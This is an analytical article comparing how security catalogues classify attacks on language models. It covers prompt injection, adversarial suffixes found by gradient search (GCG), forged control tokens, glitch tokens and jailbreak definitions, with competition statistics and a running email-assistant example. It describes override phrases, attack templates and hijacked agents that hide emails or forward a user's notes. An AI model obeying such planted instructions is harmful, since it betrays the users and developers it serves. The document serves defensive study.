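| Prompt leaking | The user asks for the first 50 characters of the preceding text | The attacker's goal |
| Role play instruction | The user asks the model to speak as a terrorist | An assigned character |
| Unsafe instruction topic | The user asks for a joke about feminism | The subject of the request |
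| Inquiry with unsafe opinion | The user asks how to improve the "quality" of migrants in order to reduce crime | A biased assumption in the question |
| Reverse exposure | The user asks for a list of gambling sites, supposedly to block them | A respectable reason for a forbidden request |

These types are much broader than prompt injection. An unsafe instruction topic is just a request, and an inquiry with an unsafe opinion may come from a user who doesn't realize the question is biased. All the examples are user messages, so none is a planted command. Goal hijacking has also changed, since in the junk food example the user overrides their own question, and no developer or other person loses control of anything.

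Sun and colleagues define instruction attacks as those written in natural language "rather than unreadable tokens". This definition separates commands a person can understand from strings that affect the model for no obvious reason. Some attacks fall in between, such as a plain command surrounded by forged control tokens.

Crowd workers, who earned double pay when a prompt exposed a safety problem, wrote 2,794 prompts for the six types. A language model then judged whether each tested model's answers were safe. Sun and colleagues report that every model did worse on instruction attacks than on the ordinary topics. But in the paper's snapshot of their public leaderboard, only the top six of the 12 models did worse on instruction attacks, and the bottom six did better. BLOOM, in last place, scored 49 out of 100 on instruction attacks and 36 on the ordinary topics.

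The leaderboard used only the public prompts, about a quarter of the total, which might explain the discrepancy. The pattern also fits GPT-3's results, because a model that follows instructions badly may fail to carry out the attack. A high score on instruction attacks can therefore reflect either good safety training or poor comprehension.

### Indirect injection

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues described attacks by third parties in *Not what you've signed up for* and named them indirect prompt injection. They argued that letting a model read text retrieved from outside is like running an untrusted program.

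They tested the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on applications they built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and instructions on that page influenced it even when the user couldn't see them. The attacker often needed to give the model only a goal, and it could then start a conversation or imitate persuasion methods by itself.

Greshake and colleagues distinguish several ways to get malicious instructions to a model. An attacker can wait for the model to find text containing them, for example on a website that the attacker has pushed up the search rankings. The attacker can also send the text or trick a user into pasting it. To hide the attack better, the attacker can use a short instruction that tells the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues classified the attacks by threat, such as fraud or data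 theft, because they expected techniques to change faster than threats.

### Where the catalogues file each case

The table shows how five schemes would classify a bare harmful request, an instruction override typed by a user, and a planted command. Some classifications are inferences from the schemes' definitions.

| Scheme | Bare harmful request | Typed override | Planted command |
|---|---|---|---|
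| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Direct instructions attack | Prompt injection, though direct instructions and social hacking also fit | Indirect instructions attack |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Prompt injection on a broad reading, otherwise no clear entry | Prompt injection (direct) | Prompt injection (indirect) |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Jailbreak, if the model gives way | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
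| NIST | Direct prompting attack | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| PIAtlas | Outside the scheme, unless the request breaks an application's rules | Instruction manipulation | Instruction manipulation |

The schemes differ most over whether a harmful request with no added attack technique counts as a prompt attack. Damianakis and Psounis exclude such requests from PIAtlas because an injection needs a trusted instruction to override, so they left collections of harmful requests out of their data. IBM considers these requests the clearest example of a direct instructions attack. A company that tested its model with a thousand of them could report a thousand prompt attacks under IBM's scheme and none under PIAtlas.

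The word "direct" also causes difficulty, because IBM distinguishes direct instructions from social hacking by how the prompt is constructed, but from indirect instructions by how it is delivered. A role-play prompt on a web page is therefore both social hacking and an indirect instructions attack. It may also be a prompt injection, because IBM's *Prompt injection attack risk for AI* covers any manipulation of the "structure, instructions or information" in a prompt. That entry looks like a parent category because it refers readers to the other prompt attacks for its types, but the Atlas lists it beside them.

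The five schemes differ least on planted commands, and four of them have a name for these attacks. Damianakis and Psounis observe that the NIST, MITRE and OWASP schemes share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection.

### The same sentence in a chat box and on a web page

Suppose an attacker writes an order to disregard all earlier instructions and reveal the system prompt. NIST and MITRE classify it as a direct injection if an employee types it into Maria's assistant, and as an indirect injection if a stranger puts it on a web page that the assistant reads. IBM's scheme classifies the typed version as prompt injection or prompt leaking and the web page version as indirect instructions. OWASP keeps both under the same entry but records a different surface for each. Only Damianakis and Psounis's PIAtlas gives both exactly the same label, because it records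 placement separately from construction.

The instruction to forward Maria's notes to that address was used to steal them, but it would have been an ordinary request if she had typed it herself. A filter that checks only the wording can't tell whether the instruction is a direct injection, an indirect one or a legitimate request.

Text that a user pastes is harder to classify as direct or indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues describe a website that adds a malicious prompt to whatever a visitor copies from it. The visitor then pastes the text into ChatGPT without reading it closely. They classify this as indirect injection because the attacker is a third party. Under Damianakis and Psounis's formal definition, the attack is direct because the text arrives in the user's message. But they also describe a direct attacker as someone acting as the user, which suggests that this attack is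 indirect. An analyst has to decide whether "direct" describes where the text arrives or who wrote it.

### Why security teams keep the distinction

Distinguishing direct from indirect attacks helps a security team work out who is attacking and how to respond, though it reveals little about how an attack is written. A direct attacker usually has an account, sees each reply and can revise the prompt. The company can limit the number of attempts or close the account. An indirect attacker may never log in. McHugh notes that one poisoned web page or document can affect every system that reads it, so attacking more victims takes little extra effort.

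An indirect attacker also has to get the instructions to the model and get the stolen data out. Repeating the instructions under many headings, as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, can make them more likely to reach the model. An employee who extracts a system prompt can read it on the screen, but the stranger who wrote to Maria has to make the assistant send an email or load an image from a web address that contains the data. Blocking those channels can stop the theft even if the model follows the instructions.

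A direct attack usually harms the company that runs the application, or outsiders if the attacker gets the model to write something like a phishing email. An indirect attack typically harms the user, who has done nothing wrong and may not notice.

McHugh separates attacks that get past a model's refusals from attacks that misuse permissions an agent already has, and the two call for different controls. Safety training can help against a request for a phishing email, but it does less to protect Maria's notes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls a model in this position an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone without authority can trick it into using its own. Limiting what the assistant may send, and to whom, protects the notes more directly.

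These differences are tendencies, and direct attackers can also misuse the assistant's permissions. For example, an employee might prompt the assistant to alter a database that the employee isn't allowed to change.

### Ranking instructions by source

Developers train models to follow a ranking of instruction sources, usually called an instruction hierarchy. Damianakis and Psounis compiled a version with six levels.

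| Authority | Source of the text |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model maker's fixed rules and safety training |
| Full | The provider's system prompt |
| High | The developer's prompt and most descriptions of tools |
| Medium | The user's message and settings |
| Low or none, depending on the vendor | The model's own earlier replies and notes |
| None | Web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files, tool outputs, messages from other agents, automatically saved memories and text quoted in a user's message |

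The main rule is that, by default, text from a lower-ranked source should not override an instruction from a higher-ranked one, however official the text sounds. Developers can teach models this rule with examples of conflicting instructions, rewarding answers that follow the higher-ranked source. Damianakis and Psounis describe prompt injection as violating this ranking below the top level, and jailbreaking as attacking the top level.

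The bottom row defines how a model should treat pasted text, but the rule can be hard to apply. If Maria quotes a stranger's message and asks for a translation, the model should translate any commands in it without obeying them. But she may not mark where the quotation begins, or she may want the model to act on someone else's instructions, for example by completing the registration steps in an email from a conference organiser. The words "by default" allow for such requests. The model then has to judge which of the email's instructions Maria meant to approve, and an attacker can try to make a harmful step look like part of the registration.

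### How well the ranking holds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The attacks came through material such as emails, web pages and code files, which are at the bottom of the ranking and should have no authority.

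Each of the 41 scenarios placed an agent in the middle of a normal task. Participants could see the earlier conversation and insert text at one point in the material the agent read next. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker had to use text inside a marketing message to make the assistant mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final answer hid the attack from the user. Nearly all scenarios required the harmful action, and most also required hiding the attack.

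Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results and against Gemini in all 37.

These rates are lower than the rates at which models obeyed, because an attack counts only if it is also concealed from the user. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the other criteria. For Opus, about a quarter of the harmful actions met them. The higher figures are more relevant to a company that cares whether its data leaves, regardless of whether the user notices.

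Dziemian and colleagues found that more capable models were slightly harder to attack, unlike the GPT-3 versions of 2022, but the relationship was weak and could have been chance. They concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. Training a model specifically to resist injection did not guarantee success either. Meta's SecAlign was trained this way, but it was among the openly available models, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

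The successful attacks were often more elaborate than an order to ignore earlier instructions. The most widely effective template described the agent's situation as a simulation and included a fake control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Another template overrode instructions by imitating a formal document that declared the standard guidelines void. Among the strategies that Dziemian and colleagues labelled, imitating the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3% compared with about 3% for all attempts. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model can process text in this style as its own reasoning. But the difference in success rates was small and a typical attempt combined four strategies, so the labels explain little about why an attack worked.

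Attacks that succeeded against Opus, a strong model, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that succeeded against Alibaba's weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Testing only on a weak model may therefore produce many successful attacks but little evidence of how vulnerable a stronger model is.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks because real attackers, unlike the participants, seldom see the conversation or know the names of the agent's tools. That is a reasonable argument about information, but the rates average over beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker could do better. Successes also accumulated at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

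The models date from 2025, and there is evidence of progress since. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. They still recommend defences outside the model, such as restricting what an agent can do and preventing untrusted text from determining its actions. The competition mostly measured models without such protection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026 and then organised a three-week contest against agents as companies deploy them. That contest is a better test of the model and its surrounding controls together.

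## Token-based attacks: several things under one name

IBM defines a specialized tokens attack as a prompt containing "specialized tokens, often algorithmically designed" to exploit weaknesses in a model. The definition doesn't explain what makes a token specialized. Engineers also commonly call control tokens "special tokens", so a reader could take the entry to cover several quite different attacks. Catalogues and researchers use token-related names for at least five things:

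- **Adversarial suffixes** are strings, often unreadable, that an algorithm finds and an attacker adds to a request.
- **Forged control tokens** imitate the markers that separate one speaker's text from another's.
- **Glitch tokens** are rare tokens that a model handles erratically.
- **Tokenisation mismatches** occur when a filter and a model split altered text into tokens differently.
- **Token-wasting prompts** make a model process or produce far more text than a task needs.

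IBM's researchers probably meant only adversarial suffixes by "token-based attacks". In *Attack Atlas*, Rawat and colleagues describe these attacks as adding an optimised string to a harmful request, and their only dataset for this type consists of such prompts.

### How an algorithm finds a suffix

Rawat and colleagues take this type from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson. IBM uses this paper as its jailbreaking example. Its method is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG.

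Suppose an employee asks the model behind Maria's email assistant to write a phishing message, and the model refuses. A model tends to continue a reply in the way it began, so the attacker looks for a suffix that makes an agreeing opening likely. Let *x* be the request, *s* a suffix of *k* tokens, and *y* an agreeing opening of *m* tokens. The attacker chooses *s* to maximise

*P*(*y* | *x*‖*s*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *x*‖*s*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *x*‖*s*‖*y*₁) × … × *P*(*yₘ* | *x*‖*s*‖*y*₁…*yₘ*₋₁).

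Each factor is the probability that the model produces the next token of the opening, given everything before it. The algorithm tries to minimize the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this product.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible suffixes of length *k* = 50, so trying them all is impossible. A computer that had tested 10¹⁸ suffixes every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶.

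The attacker can instead start with any suffix and improve it one token at a time. There are 50 positions and 99,999 possible replacements at each, which makes about 5 million possible single swaps. Running the model on all of them would still take a lot of computation, and the attacker would have to do so again after every swap.

Gradients make the search practical. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if those numbers changed slightly. If *gᵢ* is the gradient at position *i*, replacing token *a* with token *b* there changes the loss by roughly (*E*(*b*) − *E*(*a*)) · *gᵢ*, where *E* gives a token's list of numbers. One gradient calculation is therefore enough to estimate the effect of each of the 5 million swaps.

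These estimates are rough because replacing a token is a jump rather than a small change, so GCG uses them only to shortlist promising replacements for each position. It then runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist, keeps the best candidate, and repeats the process. In a typical experiment, Zou and colleagues tested 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. Testing every swap just once in the example above would require about 20 times as many.

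The attacker can also add up the losses for several requests and models to find one suffix that works on all of them. Such a suffix is more likely to transfer to a closed model.

A model may begin by agreeing and then refuse or write something useless, so an agreeing opening doesn't show that an attack succeeded. Rawat and colleagues warn that researchers often judge success by looking for stock refusal phrases. Researchers who do this can count an irrelevant answer as a success, or miss a harmful answer that begins with an apology.

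### From the results of 2023 to newer models

The suffixes that Zou and colleagues computed on open models worked for 47% of requests on GPT-4 but only 2% on Claude 2. They counted a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. These figures are now historical, and Rawat and colleagues point out that a model update, or a newer model of the same family, can sharply reduce a suffix's success rate.

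Later work has found other ways to optimise attacks on closed models. According to Damianakis and Psounis, one example in OWASP's 2026 prompt injection entry concerns fine-tuning interfaces, which let customers train a provider's model on their own examples. These interfaces may report the loss on each example, which an attacker can use to compare candidate strings without seeing the weights. In *Fun-tuning* (2025), Labunets and colleagues used this method for prompt injection on two of Google's Gemini models and succeeded in 65% to 82% of attempts. Those models are now old, but a newer model would not by itself remove the weakness, which was partly in the service around them.

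Optimisation also remains effective against many published defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. They got past most defences more than 90% of the time. Much of this success came from adapting each attack to the defence, so the result doesn't show that a suffix copied from a 2023 paper would still work.

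People can also attack recent models without any such algorithm. Damianakis and Psounis list the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in their public competition. These include fake delimiters, invented tool outputs and claims of urgency, but none is an optimised string. This may be because most participants were writing by hand, so the list is weak evidence of whether the models could resist an optimised suffix, though it does suggest that attackers seldom need one.

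Rawat and colleagues argue that gradient-based attacks require a lot of computing power and access to a model, whereas persuasive prompts are easy to write and adapt. They advise companies with limited budgets to test first for attacks that are both likely and severe. For most companies, suffixes would then be a much lower priority than role-play and plain commands.

### Why filters catch some suffixes and miss others

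A filter can flag an unreadable suffix by measuring the text's perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts its tokens poorly. Random-looking strings score higher than ordinary sentences, but so does some legitimate material, such as serial numbers or unusual computer code. A strict filter would therefore block some of the attachments that Maria needs her assistant to read.

When Rawat and colleagues used the open model Vicuna as a detector, it caught 97% of plain harmful requests but only 1% of the GCG prompts. Both datasets come from Zou and colleagues, who had used Vicuna to compute GCG suffixes. A plausible explanation is that a suffix that makes Vicuna comply with a request also makes it misjudge that request. If so, a company should be wary of using the same model to answer requests and to check them.

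SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes several copies of a prompt and compares the results, caught 81%. This fits how suffixes work, because a string optimised token by token may stop working when a few characters change, while an ordinary request keeps its meaning. A small detector trained on similar prompts did best, at 99%. These results all date from 2024 and depend on the suffixes closely resembling those GCG produces.

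Token-based attacks can produce readable prompts. Zhu and colleagues' *AutoDAN* (2023), which Rawat and colleagues cite, describes a search that favours tokens that both make the model more likely to comply and form plausible text. The resulting prompts have low perplexity even though an algorithm wrote them.

### Forged control tokens

Each control token has a written form, a short string of characters. When an application prepares text for a model, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens. If a stranger's email contains the written form of a control token, the tokeniser may convert it into the real control token. The model then receives the same marker that the application would have inserted.

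The stranger who wrote to Maria could use this to make it look as if the email had ended and a new message from the developer had begun. The instruction to forward her notes would then seem to come from the developer, whose messages carry much more authority than an email.

A developer can prevent this trick by removing such strings from untrusted text or by configuring the tokeniser to treat them as ordinary characters. This protection is unusually reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But it doesn't stop an attacker from writing something that resembles a marker, such as a plain-text label with the word "system". In Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion, style mattered more than the markers did, which suggests that such imitations can also work.

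Damianakis and Psounis separate these cases, with one technique for control tokens, another for plain-text labels and separator lines, and a third for text disguised as configuration data. All three belong to the class of structural spoofing, so an analyst who records only the class can't tell whether correct tokenisation would have stopped the attack.

*ChatInject* (2025), which they also cite, tested injecting instructions formatted with imitation chat markup into the outputs of agents' tools. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents, this formatting raised the average success rate of the attack from about 5% to 32%. This suggests that the markup weakened the ranking of sources that developers train models to follow.

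Attackers seem to turn to structural spoofing when they face a live defence. LLMail-Inject was a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by several defences. Damianakis and Psounis found structural spoofing in 76% of a sample of its attack texts, compared with 35% of the texts in the benchmarks they examined. Some participants reported imitating the tokens that start a turn or end a tool's output. The 76% figure also includes plain-text labels and invented conversations, so it overstates the use of control tokens.

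### Glitch tokens

Developers usually build a tokeniser's vocabulary before they train the model, and sometimes from different text. A string that was common in the tokeniser's text can have its own token but be rare or absent in the model's training text. The model then has almost no chance to learn what the token means, and can respond to it erratically.

In early 2023 the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found many such tokens in OpenAI's GPT models. Some were the usernames of people who had posted enormous numbers of messages on a forum. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked a model to repeat one of these tokens, the output might be an unrelated word, a claim that it couldn't hear them, or an insult.

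Most of this is a fault rather than an attack, but players of Tensor Trust have exploited it. In this online game, players try to break into one another's accounts by tricking the language model that guards each account. The game's creators identified 16 attack strategies in the players' prompts. Damianakis and Psounis classify one of these, built around a single rare token, as a glitch token attack.

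A glitch token is tied to a particular vocabulary and training run, so it may have no effect on the next model. Developers can look for tokens whose embeddings barely changed during training, then retrain or remove them. An attacker can find a glitch token by accident and use it by hand, whereas a suffix has to be found by searching for text that makes the model comply.

### Tokenisation mismatches and token smuggling

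A filter is often a separate, smaller model with its own tokeniser. An attacker can alter a word so that the filter's tokeniser splits it into unfamiliar pieces, while the main model can still interpret it.

Suppose the filter at Maria's company has learned to recognise "Heron", the code name of the planned merger, as a single token. If an employee adds a letter to the front of the word, the filter's tokeniser splits it into pieces, none of which is that token. The larger model was trained on a lot of misspelled text and can still guess what the employee meant.

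In *TokenBreak* (2025), Schulz, Yeung and Evans of HiddenLayer tested this method on text classifiers. It worked on classifiers that used byte-pair encoding or WordPiece, two common ways of building a vocabulary, but not on those that used a third, Unigram. A company could therefore reduce its exposure by choosing a filter with a Unigram tokeniser, without retraining the model that the filter protects.

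A mismatch is hard to diagnose from the text alone. The misspelled "Heron" would also get past a simple exact-word filter with no tokeniser. IBM includes typographical errors and irregular spacing under encoded interactions, which is reasonable for both cases because the attacker does the same thing in each. But the company can't tell from the label whether to change the tokeniser or stop relying on exact matches. Rawat and colleagues recommend that a guardrail catch oddly spaced and translated versions of a forbidden request as well as the original wording.

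Despite its name, "token smuggling" usually means something other than this attack. Rawat and colleagues use the term for requests written in Base64 or Morse code, and Damianakis and Psounis, in their comparison, also match the category of that name in Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark to encoding. Those attacks use ordinary ciphers and work even if the filter and the model have identical tokenisers.

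### Prompts that waste tokens

Providers usually charge by the token, and every token takes computing time. An attacker can therefore do damage by making a model read or write too much. Someone might ask Maria's assistant for an endless list, or plant an instruction in an email that makes the assistant run a long series of unnecessary tool calls. Other users would then wait longer, or the company would get a large bill.

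Iyer and colleagues report that published attacks have multiplied token use by up to 46. They also found that none of six public benchmarks tested for attacks that disrupt a service, so a model that scores well on them might still be easy to exploit this way.

Token-wasting prompts share a goal but are constructed in different ways. Of the 27 categories of service disruption in Iyer and colleagues' matrix, 13 rely on instructions, seven on the model's internal workings, four on indirect injection, two on persuasion and one on obfuscation. A plain, readable instruction can waste as many tokens as an elaborate puzzle, so Parker and colleagues treat resource exhaustion as an objective.

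IBM's context overload also involves excessive tokens, but the aim is to make the model comply with the attacker's request, and the cost is incidental. A long prompt could both gain compliance and raise costs, though the defences differ. Caps on reply length, spending per user and the number of tool calls all reduce waste however the attacker words the prompt, but they would not prevent a short harmful reply.

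OWASP's 2025 entry on unbounded consumption covers more than wasteful prompts. According to SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models*, it includes service failures, financial losses and the theft of intellectual property through uncontrolled use of a model. An attacker who sends thousands of ordinary questions could fall under this entry.

### Where the catalogues put each attack

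The table shows where six schemes would put each of the five attacks. Some placements are inferences from the schemes' definitions, because several of them don't mention every attack.

| Scheme | Adversarial suffix | Forged control tokens | Glitch tokens | Altered text that splits differently | Token-wasting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Specialized tokens, with the best-known example under jailbreaking | Specialized tokens on a literal reading, otherwise prompt injection | Specialized tokens | Encoded interactions | None among the prompt attacks |
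| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Unbounded consumption |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Jailbreak | LLM Prompt Injection | No clear entry | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Agentic Resource Consumption, for agents |
| HiddenLayer | Algorithmic attacks | Control token injection or spoofing | Glitch tokens | Token-aware prompting or character insertion | Stop-token prevention, with the goal listed separately |
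| NIST | Optimisation-based attacks, or execution triggers if planted in outside material | No clear entry | No clear entry | Special encoding | Availability, through increased computation |
| PIAtlas | Obfuscation (non-semantic sequence) | Structural spoofing (control tokens) | Obfuscation (non-semantic sequence) | Obfuscation (character perturbation) | Outside the scheme, as a goal |

IBM's "specialized tokens" entry could cover three of the five attacks, although they need different defences. A perplexity filter may catch an adversarial suffix but miss a forged control token in otherwise readable text. HiddenLayer uses the most precise names, which would help a tester try each attack separately.

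Forged control tokens are the easiest token-based attack to miss in the official catalogues. Damianakis and Psounis compared 29 schemes in detail and found that only eight had a category for any kind of structural spoofing. NIST and OWASP's Top 10 had none. NIST mentions an end-of-text token only as a way to cut off a model's output, and the Top 10 mentions forged markings only in its advice on defences. OWASP's *2. Input threats*, part of a separate guide called the AI Exchange, comes closer by listing forged structured messages between agents as their own threat, alongside prompt injection.

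NIST's "execution triggers" also show that suffixes aren't only for jailbreaking. Attackers put these optimised strings around an instruction in a document to make a model more likely to follow it. The stranger who wrote to Maria could use one to make the assistant forward her notes. Since that theft may not need a jailbreak, it would be wrong to classify the string under MITRE's jailbreak entry.

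### A type of attack or the product of a search?

IBM treats an adversarial suffix as a type of prompt attack, while NIST classifies it by the search that produced it. Damianakis and Psounis classify it by how it looks and reject the search as a basis for classification. Iyer and colleagues list GCG, a search method, among 77 categories of methods for generating attacks, and put the suffixes it produces under obfuscation. They track references to the method and to the suffix separately to avoid counting the same attack twice.

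Whether an attack string is readable doesn't show whether the attacker used an algorithm to find it. An attacker can copy an unreadable suffix from a published paper without running an optimiser, and the model receives the same tokens as if they had run one. A glitch token that someone found by accident can look just as meaningless. *AutoDAN*, however, uses gradients and produces readable text.

This is a reason to remove the phrase "often algorithmically designed" from IBM's definition. Analysts could then apply the definition to the text, although IBM would still have to explain which tokens are specialized.

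Labelling by appearance also has a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis define obfuscation as a change that makes an instruction harder to inspect while preserving its meaning, but a suffix usually leaves the harmful request in plain view and adds a string next to it. They acknowledge that such strings act on the model's processing rather than on inspection, so the technique fits poorly in the obfuscation class. They also suggest that GCG's strings work by forcing the model to begin its reply with agreement, which would be output coercion. But the text contains no request for a particular opening, so an annotator couldn't see this without knowing what the algorithm was optimising.

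A defender who treats the suffix as a type of attack has reason to look for its form. They can measure perplexity, test each prompt with small random changes, and block published strings. These measures work against someone who copies a suffix, even if the defender never observes the search that produced it. They are weaker when the search produces ordinary sentences. A test set of only GCG strings wouldn't reveal this weakness, because a filter could score well by recognising gibberish.

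Because attackers find the suffix by searching, one defence is to make the search harder. A provider can limit repeated queries, look for long runs of nearly identical prompts, and reveal less about the model's probabilities or training loss. It can also test its own system with an optimiser that takes the filter into account, then repeat the test after each update. These measures apply to readable attacks as well. They do little against a suffix that an attacker computed on an open model and then used on a closed one, since the attacker may need only one query.

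Maria's company rents its model, so it can't stop anyone from running an optimiser on a similar open model. It can filter the text that reaches the assistant and limit what the assistant may send. Its provider has more influence over an attacker's search, because it decides what the fine-tuning service reveals and how many attempts each account gets.

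## Jailbreaking: a technique, a goal or a result

"Jailbreaking" originally meant removing the restrictions on a phone, usually an iPhone. In AI it means getting a model to bypass its restrictions. People disagree about which restrictions count, whether the attempt has to succeed, and how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection.

IBM's publications describe the relationship between jailbreaking and prompt injection in four ways. The AI Risk Atlas lists them as separate risks. Krantz and Jonker, in *AI jailbreak*, present prompt injection as one technique for jailbreaking, while Brodsky, in *When AI chatbots break bad*, uses the terms interchangeably. IBM's explainer on prompt injection describes them as distinct techniques, each of which can aid the other.

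How a report defines jailbreaking affects how people read its statistics. Krantz and Jonker cite a study in which 20% of jailbreak attempts succeeded and 90% of the successful attacks leaked data. A reader who thinks jailbreaks are for getting bomb recipes could misunderstand the second figure, because a model can leak a company's data without producing anything its safety training forbids.

### How the definitions differ

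Rawat and colleagues define a jailbreak by its result. The prompt must bypass all of a model's safeguards and make it produce unsafe output, so a prompt that the model refuses doesn't qualify. IBM's Risk Atlas also includes attempts. The difference matters to a company that filters its inputs, because the filter stops attacks before the model answers and nobody finds out which ones would have worked. The company can count those blocked prompts as jailbreaking attacks under the Atlas's definition, but not under the researchers'.

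According to MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, jailbreaking is a technique that attackers use to achieve another goal, and it can target the guardrails around a model as well as the model's trained behaviour.

Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's own safety training, and its goal, which is to get content that the model learned to refuse. They define prompt injection by its method, in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. An attack can therefore be both, and neither category contains the other. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, makes nearly the same distinction. For him, an injection requires someone to join trusted and untrusted text, while a jailbreak attacks the safety filters built into the model.

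OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input causes the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. Read strictly, "entirely" would exclude a prompt that gets one forbidden answer from a model that still refuses everything else. OWASP probably didn't intend to exclude such prompts, since most jailbreaks are of this kind.

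In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output, so the attack has to come from the main user.

Sander Schulhoff writes on the training site Learn Prompting that he used to consider jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection. He now treats them as separate problems, after an online discussion in which Willison explained the distinction and Kai Greshake, who helped to name indirect injection, drew a diagram of it.

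### Four test cases

Four cases show where the definitions diverge. Damianakis and Psounis use versions of the first three.

- **Disguised request.** A user asks a model with no system prompt for a napalm recipe, disguised as a story that a late grandmother used to tell.
- **Leaked prompt.** An employee gets Maria's email assistant to reveal its system prompt.
- **Competitor.** A customer gets a shop's support chatbot to recommend a competitor, which the developer had told it not to do.
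- **Web page.** Maria asks her assistant to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page tells it to write phishing emails to her contacts, and gets past the safety training that would normally make it refuse.

The table shows which attacks count as jailbreaks if they succeed. Several of the answers are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

| Definition | Disguised request | Leaked prompt | Competitor | Web page |
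|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Yes | Only if a guardrail protected the prompt | Only if the developer's rule is a guardrail | Yes |
| Rawat and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| OWASP (2025) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | Only if a guardrail protected the prompt | Only if the developer's rule is a guardrail | Yes |
| NIST | Yes | Possibly, though prompt extraction has its own entry | Possibly | No |
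| Willison | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Yes | No | No | Yes |

All seven definitions of jailbreaking include the disguised request, but the schemes disagree about whether it is also a prompt injection. OWASP classifies all jailbreaks as prompt injections, so it counts the disguised request as one. Willison says it isn't one, as do Damianakis and Psounis, because the model had no trusted instructions to override.

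Whether the leaked prompt and the competitor recommendation are jailbreaks depends on what counts as a guardrail. The shop's developer may well regard "don't recommend competitors" as one, in which case the customer's trick fits IBM's and MITRE's definitions. A safety researcher would not expect it to be counted as a jailbreak, since nothing harmful happened.

Willison, like Damianakis and Psounis, avoids this problem by asking whether the attack defeated the model's own safety training. But an outsider often can't tell where a restriction comes from. Willison notes that many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, as ChatGPT did with its limits on generating images. Under this test, overriding one of those rules is an injection and getting past the same rule in the model's training is a jailbreak, even though the user sees the same refusal disappear in both cases.

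A real incident resembles the web page case. In a May 2023 talk, Willison showed a page with tiny hidden text that made Microsoft's Bing chatbot return to "Sydney", a persona Microsoft had been trying to suppress. The text included an instruction to answer any message, however unethical. This was clearly a prompt injection, but whether it was also a jailbreak under Willison's definition depends on how Microsoft had tried to suppress the persona, which the chatbot's replies didn't show.

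Only NIST's definition excludes the web page, because the text didn't come from Maria. NIST's index also doesn't list indirect injection under misuse, so an analyst who follows it would have to record the phishing emails under a different objective, and the record wouldn't show that the model's safety training failed.

### Why safety training fails

A jailbreak is possible because a model can still do things that its developer has trained it not to do. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why that training fails, and later taxonomies have relied heavily on them.

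In a **competing objectives** attack, the attacker sets the model's safety training against its other training, as in role-play. Wei and colleagues give the example of prefix injection, which IBM's researchers call a leading response. The user tells the model to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement. The phrase looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase and then continues with the answer.

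**Mismatched generalization** occurs when a model understands an input that its safety training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues' main example is a request written in Base64, an encoding that large models learn from internet text.

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve either problem. They trace competing objectives to what developers optimise, using the example of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method they describe as the basis for GPT-4's. In simplified form, that method looks for the model that maximises

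*R* − *βD* + *γL*.

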